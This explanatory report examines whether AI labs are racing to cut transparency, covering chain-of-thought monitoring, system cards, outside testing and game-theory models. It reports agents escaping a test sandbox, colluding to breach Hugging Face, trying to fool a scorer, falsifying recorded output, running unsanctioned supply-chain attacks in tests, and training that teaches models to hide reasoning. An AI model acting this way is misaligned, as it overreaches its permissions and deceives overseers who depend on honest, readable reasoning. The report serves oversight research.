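# The race to the bottom on transparency among AI labs, and the rules that could prevent it

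## What do AI labs show outsiders, and what would a race to the bottom mean?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that develop AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their models increasingly work as agents that write and run code, browse the internet and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People outside the lab, and many inside it, can judge such a system only by what the lab lets them see. This is the lab's transparency, and it has three parts: monitorability (how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing), disclosure (what the lab publishes) and safety testing, by the lab or by outsiders.

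Testing takes time, publication can give away secrets, and a model with readable reasoning may be slower or more expensive to run. A lab might willingly accept these drawbacks if its rivals did the same, but still cut back because it expects them not to. In a race to the bottom, every lab reasons this way, and standards fall across the industry even though each lab would rather have kept them.

### Reading a model's reasoning

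Most frontier models work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. A person or another program can read this text. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, counts the chain of thought among the evidence an overseer can use. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

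UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that agents produce too much text for people to read, so labs commonly use one model to monitor another. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one such system, which the company uses internally. It starts with probes that read a model's internal numbers, passes through a reviewing model and two further stages of automated investigation, and ends with a human response. The reviewers check reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage. A severe alert pages staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

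Monitors benefit from seeing a model's reasoning as well as its actions, because actions are often ambiguous. An agent that opens a configuration file may be fixing a bug or looking for a password, and its chain of thought may show which. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) nonetheless calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. It also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their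 reasoning as they grow more capable. Some design changes could add to the difficulty, such as recurrent depth, which runs part of a model repeatedly before it writes anything.

A lab's own security and research staff are the main users of a model's readable reasoning. Evaluators need it too, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than elsewhere, and its reasoning is one of the few places where that recognition might show. Customers who give an agent access to their own systems benefit indirectly. Without readable reasoning, an overseer can still see the model's actions, but learns of a plan only once the model has begun to carry it out.

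### Publishing and testing

A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a model to describe the model's capabilities, risks and test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many topics, including attempts to bypass the model's safeguards through prompting, false statements, deception of users and unintended communication between agents. Nearly thirty pages cover monitorability. The card also includes evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a private testing organisation.

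The card builds on the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, assesses biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sorts its tests by whether they bear on a "High" or a "Critical" level of capability. Readers can use the card to check whether the lab kept the commitments it had made in its framework. Customers use cards to decide what to trust a model with. Regulators can check them against the law and the lab's own policy, and journalists and researchers use them to inform the public. Without cards, the public would have to rely on marketing, leaks and its own trial and error.

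A card is still the lab's account of its own product, which is why there is a case for third-party evaluators, outside bodies that test a model or check a lab's claims about it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment when told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing real was at risk, and the testers switched off the filters that would normally block such activity. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra ran supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI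 simulations*). Because the filters were off, that figure measures what the model attempts, not what a customer would encounter. But the test gives regulators and customers an independent comparison of OpenAI's models, which they could hardly get any other way.

Outside testers mostly work at the lab's invitation, which limits them. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, said that because labs grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

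### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that was running with reduced safeguards and that the company never meant to release.

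OpenAI's technical report places the breach between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own models. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the breach began, made the connection on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

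METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, then sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw chains of thought, and from the messages the agents had left for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

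A log of commands would have shown the break-in but left its purpose unclear, because many of the agents already had the answers to their exercises. Their reasoning and messages showed that they were looking for ways to fool an automated scorer. They had concluded from a research paper that it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had never switched on any such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's own account puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. A safety team would look for somewhat different faults in training depending on which explanation it accepted, and nobody could weigh the two without the agents' reasoning and messages.

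The chains of thought also show agents recognizing that they were out of bounds. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but went ahead after another agent sent it a go signal. Others declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". A monitor can catch sentences like these before the damage happens. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

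That estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but it is a company's judgement after the event. OpenAI reviewed the old transcripts with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident, so good results on those transcripts are weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar attack. The effectiveness of safeguards was also outside the scope of METR's agreement with OpenAI. An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to the same kind of evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

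The written record also had flaws. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded output of their actions, though METR saw only small and obvious attempts at this. There was too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. They also had little other evidence. Henry (2026) points out in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any examination of the model's internal computations.

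Disclosing the attack took longer than detecting it. On 24 July Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's full account appeared on 26 August. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR took no payment and praised OpenAI for opening its files. It also admitted that it worried harsh findings might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stood by its conclusions.

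Labs time their system cards and outside tests to a model's public release, but this model did its harm in the laboratory. Better system cards would not close that gap. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concluded in remarks quoted by Axios that release "is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

### What counts as a race to the bottom

The idea of a race to the bottom comes from an argument about American company law. A business in the United States can take its charter, the legal act that creates it, from one state and trade in all the others, and the state that grants the charter collects fees and taxes. In 1933 the Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida tax on chain stores in *Liggett v. Lee*. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in part, described a race among the states that was "one not of diligence but of laxity." By his account, the industrial states gave up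 their old limits on the size and powers of corporations because they had come to think the limits futile, not because they thought them bad. Any company could escape the limits by incorporating in a laxer state.

William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974 that states were in a "race for the bottom," led by Delaware, to attract company managers at the expense of shareholders. He proposed a minimum standard in federal law for every company it covered, whichever state had chartered it. Ralph Winter of Yale replied in 1977 that the competition might well be healthy. Investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home state protected them badly, so managers who needed capital had a reason to choose a state with good law. Cary and Winter agreed that states were competing and that the rules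 had loosened, but disagreed about whether anyone was worse off as a result.

A race to the bottom, then, is a process in which each competitor lowers a standard because others do or may, leaving all of them worse off than if all had kept it. Game theorists often model it as a prisoner's dilemma. Before a decline in AI transparency counts as one, three things need showing:

1. A standard fell.
2. Competition caused the fall.
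3. The competitors would have preferred a common higher standard.

Showing that a standard fell requires a comparison over time, and a bad outcome alone is not enough. The Hugging Face incident exposed a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring, but the company had historically focused its monitors on coding work rather than research evaluations. By that account, it had never monitored these tests, so it had no earlier standard to abandon.

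The cause of a decline is harder to establish, because monitorability can fall without any lab deciding to lower it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from UK AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Either competition or ordinary technical progress could produce that trend. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that "technical and commercial pressures" could end visibility into AI reasoning. Attributing a decline to competition would require more specific evidence, such as a lab dropping a practice soon after a rival did, or internal documents that give a rival's speed as the reason.

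A race to the bottom requires that the competitors themselves would prefer a higher common standard, which is the easiest condition to forget. Delaware, as Cary described it, would not meet this condition, because the state did very well out of its charters and the losers, if there were any, were shareholders. There is some sign that AI researchers share such a preference. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. But researchers do not set company strategy, and signing a paper is much easier than delaying a model. If labs would prefer a higher common standard, a rule that binds them all gives each one something it wants but could not safely choose alone. If they would have disclosed less even without competition, to save money or keep secrets,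 a rule may still be worth having for the public's sake, but its supporters should expect the labs to oppose it.

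## Why would a lab cut transparency that it would rather keep?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It gives a simple explanation of how rivalry can push labs into a race to the bottom and what would prevent it.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs compete for the same customers, and each must decide whether to keep its transparency or cut it. A cut might mean building a model whose reasoning nobody can read, publishing less in a system card, or testing for days instead of weeks. Cutting saves time or money, or protects a secret, and so takes business from the rival. If only one lab cuts, it gains an advantage *d* and its rival loses *d*. If both cut, neither gains on the other.

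A cut by either lab also harms both. A model that nobody could monitor properly might cause an accident, and customers and lawmakers might then turn against the whole industry. Suppose the first cut does each lab an expected harm of *h*₁, and the second adds *h*₂. The units are arbitrary, since only the relative sizes matter.

| Outcome for a lab | Formula | Prisoner's dilemma (*d* = 3, *h*₁ = 1, *h*₂ = 1) | Stag hunt (*d* = 3, *h*₁ = 4, *h*₂ = 1) |
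|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It cuts, the rival keeps | *d* − *h*₁ | 2 | −1 |
| It keeps, the rival cuts | −*d* − *h*₁ | −4 | −7 |
| Both labs cut | −*h*₁ − *h*₂ | −2 | −5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a lab's rival keeps its transparency, the lab gets 0 by keeping its own and 2 by cutting it. If the rival cuts, the lab gets −4 by keeping and −2 by cutting. Cutting is better by 2 in both cases, so neither lab needs to guess what the other will do. Both cut and get −2, although both would have got 0 if they had kept their transparency. Promises do not help, because a lab that fully believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

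The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Here the first cut does much more harm, perhaps because one unreadable model is enough to cause a serious accident. A lab whose rival keeps its transparency now does better by keeping its own (0 against −1), but a lab whose rival cuts still does better by cutting (−5 against −7). Whether both labs keep or both cut, the pattern will last once established. Trust could therefore be enough to preserve transparency, but the labs would need a lot of it. Compared with cutting, keeping leaves a lab 1 better off if its rival keeps and 2 worse off if its rival cuts, so keeping is the better bet only if the lab thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to keep.

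In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty can make keeping transparency the better choice even if the labs don't trust each other. Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty *f* with probability *p* on a lab that cuts transparency. The lab then expects to lose *pf* by cutting, so keeping is better once *pf* exceeds *d* − *h*₁, which is 2. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of detecting a cut, the penalty must be above 8. If it would catch nine cuts in ten, a penalty of 2.3 is enough, so better detection can reduce the need for very large fines. In the stag hunt, even a weak penalty helps, because an expected loss of 1 lowers the confidence each lab needs in its rival from two-thirds to one-third.

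Nobody has measured *d*, *h*₁ and *h*₂ for real labs in common units, though researchers have begun to measure one part of *d*, the monitorability tax. The toy model also ignores that real labs differ from one another, make partial cuts, and sometimes lose transparency without deciding to. It includes only harms that the labs themselves bear, so an accident that hurts outsiders counts only if it also harms the labs through lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. Two labs could therefore be content with a standard that the public would find far too low.

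Some labs might want to cut transparency even without a rival. If each cut in the prisoner's dilemma also saved the lab making it 3 in ordinary costs, each lab would get 1 if both cut, which is more than it would get if both kept their transparency. Standards would fall, but this wouldn't be a race to the bottom, because both labs would prefer the result.

### Do the labs want the same thing?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, thinks people apply the prisoner's dilemma to AI far too readily. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he argued that too many companies do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. If Anthropic stepped back, he said, they would welcome the better chance of winning. He repeated the point in *Responsible Scaling Policy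 v3* (2026), writing that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

If he is right, the two-lab game changes, because a lab that ignores the harm altogether gains 3 by cutting transparency, whatever its rival does. Trusting its rival would not change its choice, and a careful lab that knows this will cut as well, even in the stag hunt. Only an expected penalty above 3 would stop the indifferent lab. So Karnofsky's objection weakens the case for relying on goodwill and, if anything, strengthens the case for enforcement. He says in the interview that getting risk really low would require everyone to comply with the same rules.

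Karnofsky has a stake in the question because his wife is Anthropic's co-founder and president, and his argument justifies the company's staying in the race. But in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. This is good evidence that many people inside the labs feel trapped by competition, but the signatories are not a random sample of lab employees and do not speak for their companies.

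Karnofsky and the signatories were talking about speed. A company that would never agree to slow down might still agree to publish its test results, which is a much smaller sacrifice. The labs could be in a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to build and a stag hunt over how much to disclose.

### A race with many teams

The two-lab game leaves out how many competitors there are and how close they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the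 result is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by skimping on safety.

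In the first case, a team knows nobody's capability, not even its own. If it lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won raises its expected payoff by *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a one-in-*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), and every team chooses that safety level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

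Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the number of teams can matter. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. But if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

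Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger because a team can then see when taking a risk would win the race. If every team's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety level at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while one that is at least 1 ahead can take every precaution. A team that cannot see the gap has to go by the average case, in which a small cut in safety seldom decides the race. However, where enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

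The dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability, so this is not an argument against transparency in general. But knowing that a rival still monitors its models and tests them properly could reassure a lab that it need not cut back. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. A system card contains both kinds of information, and withholding the capability scores would probably achieve little, since rivals can test a model themselves once it is on sale.

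The model's biggest simplification is that the race ends once, with one winner and one prize. Real labs release new AI systems repeatedly and can learn from what happened last time.

### When do competitors cooperate?

Repetition is one reason for hope in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The authors, then all at OpenAI, treated safe development as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. By their account, a company is more likely to cooperate the more of these conditions hold:

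1. It trusts the others to cooperate.
2. It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
3. It loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
4. It gains little by taking advantage of others who cooperate.
5. It loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the two-lab game, more trust can lead a lab to stay transparent if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference until something changes the payoffs, such as a fine, a lawsuit or customers who pay more for safety.

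Repeated play can also change the labs' incentives. Suppose that two labs in the prisoner's dilemma each keep their transparency until the other cuts, and then cut for good. A lab that cuts first gains 2 at once but loses 2 in every later round, so keeping transparency is better if the chance of a further round is always above one-half. The threat of retaliation only works if the rival would notice the cut. It also works less well if progress is very fast because, as Askell and colleagues point out, the labs may then behave as if only one round were left.

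Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain so much from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it might harm are not customers, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company could pay. Close competition makes the problem worse, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the argument assumes that being first is valuable. If followers can copy the leader cheaply and learn from its mistakes, there is less reason to rush.

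Anthropic used this reasoning when it changed its safety framework. It had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

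Here a lab openly gives its rivals' behaviour as the reason for weakening a commitment, but that commitment concerned safeguards and pauses. The same rewrite increased disclosure by adding regular Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from the company's models. The old commitment was also less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that it had always contained an escape clause that applied if competitors did not take similar precautions.

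One promise in the new policy fits the stag hunt almost exactly. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with comparably powerful models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it can. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether this condition holds. Other labs also take competitors into account. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose frameworks consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. One lab's weaker safeguards could therefore give the others grounds to lower theirs.

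Transparency differs from most standards that companies might abandon under pressure because it is also how labs find out whether to trust one another. A lab that publishes less gives its rivals less reason to believe that it still tests its models carefully, and they may respond by testing or publishing less themselves. Askell and colleagues expected both gains and losses of trust to reinforce themselves in this way.

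### Why a lab might disclose anyway

A well-known counterargument from economics is that a company will disclose without any law or agreement if buyers treat silence as a bad sign, because saying nothing looks worse than the truth. Sanford Grossman set out a version in 1981, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled buyers who assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

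Suppose five labs have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know the scores but not which lab has which, and they pay each lab an amount equal to the score they expect it to have. If every lab stays silent, each receives the average, 3. The labs with scores of 4 and 5 can do better by publishing their scores. Customers then realise that the silent labs average only 2, so the lab with a score of 3 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the lab with a score of 2 also publishes. Only the worst lab has no reason to publish, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

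The result depends on labs losing little by disclosing. Suppose a lab loses 1.2 by publishing, in staff time and in secrets that rivals can use. The two best labs still publish, keeping 3.8 and 2.8, but the lab with a score of 3 would keep only 1.8, so it does better to stay silent and receive 2. The two worst labs can then stay silent too, because outsiders can't tell the three apart. If the loss is 2.5, no lab publishes. OpenAI limited what METR could quote about the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that frontier labs take such losses seriously.

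Customers must also be able to believe what labs disclose, and they must read it. If nobody can check the scores, the worst lab can claim a 5, so customers ignore every claim and pay every lab 3. If only a quarter of customers read the disclosures, the best lab gains an average of 0.5 by disclosing its score when no other lab does, which is less than the 1.2 that disclosure costs. Customers who don't read disclosures also draw no conclusion from silence, so a bad lab loses little by staying silent.

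A lab that never ran a safety test can truthfully say that it has no result to publish. If customers cannot tell whether a model failed a test or was never tested, they have less reason to assume that it failed. A lab that expects a bad result may therefore prefer not to run the test.

Companies outside AI do not always follow the simple theory. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a post on Columbia Law School's blog, cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them. Restaurants with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from those below them. A famous institution may feel that it has nothing to prove. If the same is true in AI, the labs that build the most powerful models might feel the least need to disclose, because they are also the best known.

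The argument helps explain why labs publish long system cards. But buyers can only reward what they care about. A business choosing a coding agent wants to know whether the agent will delete files or leak data. It has much less reason to pay extra for evidence that the agent would not help a stranger attack another company.

### Can one careful lab start a race to the top?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that one company can lead others to improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this "race to the top" as making safety something on which AI companies compete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how he thinks it works. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and it asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he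 writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

Suppose that in the two-lab game, when one lab keeps its transparency and the other cuts, the first wins recruits and customers worth *r* from the second. The advantage of cutting then falls from 3 to 3 − *r*. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping becomes the better choice once *r* exceeds 2, the same threshold as for the expected penalty. If *r* is below 2, the lab that keeps its transparency alone loses less than it would without the reward, but its rival still gains by cutting. With *r* = 1, for example, the lab that keeps alone gets −3 instead of −4. If a lab sets a good example but gets no reward for it, *r* is 0 and the payoffs stay the same.

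The claim is much stronger in the stag hunt. With a reward of 1, each lab needs to be only one-third confident, rather than two-thirds, that others will stay transparent before it does the same. The example can also raise labs' confidence by showing that at least one lab means what it says. Publishing a less burdensome way to keep models readable would help in either game, because it reduces what every lab gains by cutting transparency. It might even persuade a lab that does not believe in the risks, if the remaining burden is smaller than the reward from recruits and customers.

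As with voluntary disclosure, the reward depends on what outsiders can see. Recruits can compare published policies and reports, and Karnofsky expects such comparisons to push other labs to improve theirs. But recruits and customers can't easily tell whether a lab has stopped monitoring its internal research runs. Unless someone independent checks labs' internal practices, a race to the top is therefore more likely to improve their documents than those practices.

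There is some evidence that labs follow each other's examples. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, though the prospect of regulation may also have encouraged them. Amodei's account of recruitment is first-hand, but he names no companies and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. A lab's example can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worried that other labs would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like its Risk Reports. They praised a clause in which Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model for this, so the clause mostly covers improvements that take little money or time.

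A more recent test of acting alone came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to be ruinous, though one day's share price cannot show why. A short delay by a strong competitor is also an easier test than a permanent disadvantage. OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), a much smaller commitment than delaying a model of its own.

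Amodei concedes that a race to the top works best when the careful company leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take full precautions only if it is well ahead, which gives every lab that considers itself the careful one a safety argument for moving faster. Karpf (2026), a critic of letting the industry regulate itself, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but sees a conflict of interest, because Anthropic is currently winning the race.

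Amodei, too, wants regulation to back up his company's example. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. By November he was proposing legislation that would include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties.

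## How do AI models become harder to monitor, and what does it cost to prevent that?

The two-lab game doesn't cover cases where labs lose transparency without deciding to. A lab can make its models' reasoning unreadable by choosing a different design, but also by accident in training or by making its models better. Labs can promise one another to avoid a design, but it is much harder to see what they could promise if reasoning becomes unreadable as a side effect of better models.

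### Why models write down long reasoning

Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. To choose the next token, the model converts the text so far into numbers and passes them up through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again at the bottom layer.

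Suppose a toy model has four layers. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer, so the model can do at most four steps in a row in one pass. Results from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes text and reads it on the next pass. A problem that takes 20 steps in a row therefore needs at least five passes, and the text the model writes between them has to carry the intermediate results.

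*Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the chain of thought as a transformer's working memory. Its central claim is that a transformer must use this memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it contains. The model must write because it has a limited number of layers. The text is readable because, during pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of human writing and so picks up words with their usual meanings.

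Even on a hard task, though, a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest in its layers. A harmful act that needs little thought may leave no written trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says many of the worst harms, such as sabotage, would likely need extended reasoning, but leaves the question open. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Monitors have caught misbehaviour in this reasoning too, but training can remove the tendency to write it out more easily than it can remove a limit set by the model's layers.

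### How training can spoil the record

Labs teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a grader rewards the good attempts. If the grader scores only the final answer, the chain of thought has to be useful but does not have to seem acceptable to a reader. A lab may be tempted to grade the reasoning as well, to make it shorter or tidier, or to keep offensive remarks out of it. But a model penalized for writing "I will cheat" may learn to omit the sentence and cheat anyway.

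*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that models under this kind of pressure learned to hide their reasoning in some earlier experiments, while in others the reasoning stayed legible. Grading the reasoning might also teach models to reason more safely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that a promise never to touch the chain of thought could rule out useful safety methods.

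OpenAI tries to avoid grading its models' reasoning, but did so by accident while training GPT-5.4 Thinking and some other models. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that such analyses could miss a rare change in what a model reveals. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a harmful goal in one attempt in a thousand, training could have taught it to stop mentioning the goal without changing anything else, and its overall monitorability score would have stayed the same. The reviewer thought OpenAI's staff might well have read enough attempts to rule this out, but the public evidence does not.

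*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model can learn to hide its reasoning even if the grader sees only its answers. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, because each token depends on the ones before it, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

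Publishing the chain of thought could create the same kind of pressure. If customers could read everything a model wrote, an embarrassing passage might bring bad press or a lawsuit, so the lab would have a reason to train the model to sound better. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore doesn't recommend for or against showing the chain of thought to users. A rule that simply demands more transparency could make models harder to monitor.

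The most obvious commercial pressure is to shorten a model's reasoning, because a lab pays for the computing behind every token. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to reach correct answers with less reasoning, and had another model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 rounds of training and to 3.48 after 200. On competition mathematics, it fell from 3.87 to 3.63. These losses are modest, but the training was not meant to hide anything, and the second 100 rounds lowered the science score nearly as much as the first.

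### Designs that reason without writing

Recurrent depth is a different design that can remove the need to write out intermediate steps. The toy model might run its two middle layers three times before it produces a token. It can then take eight steps in a row instead of four, with the same four layers. It still writes a token at the end of each pass, which limits how many hidden steps it can take in a row.

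Other forms of latent reasoning let a model take many more steps before writing a token. The model can feed the numbers from its top layer straight back into the bottom one instead of turning them into a token. After ten rounds, the toy model has taken 40 steps without writing anything.

| Design of the four-layer model | Longest run of steps without readable text |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 4 |
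| Two middle layers run three times | 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8 |
| Ten rounds of latent reasoning | 10 × 4 = 40 |

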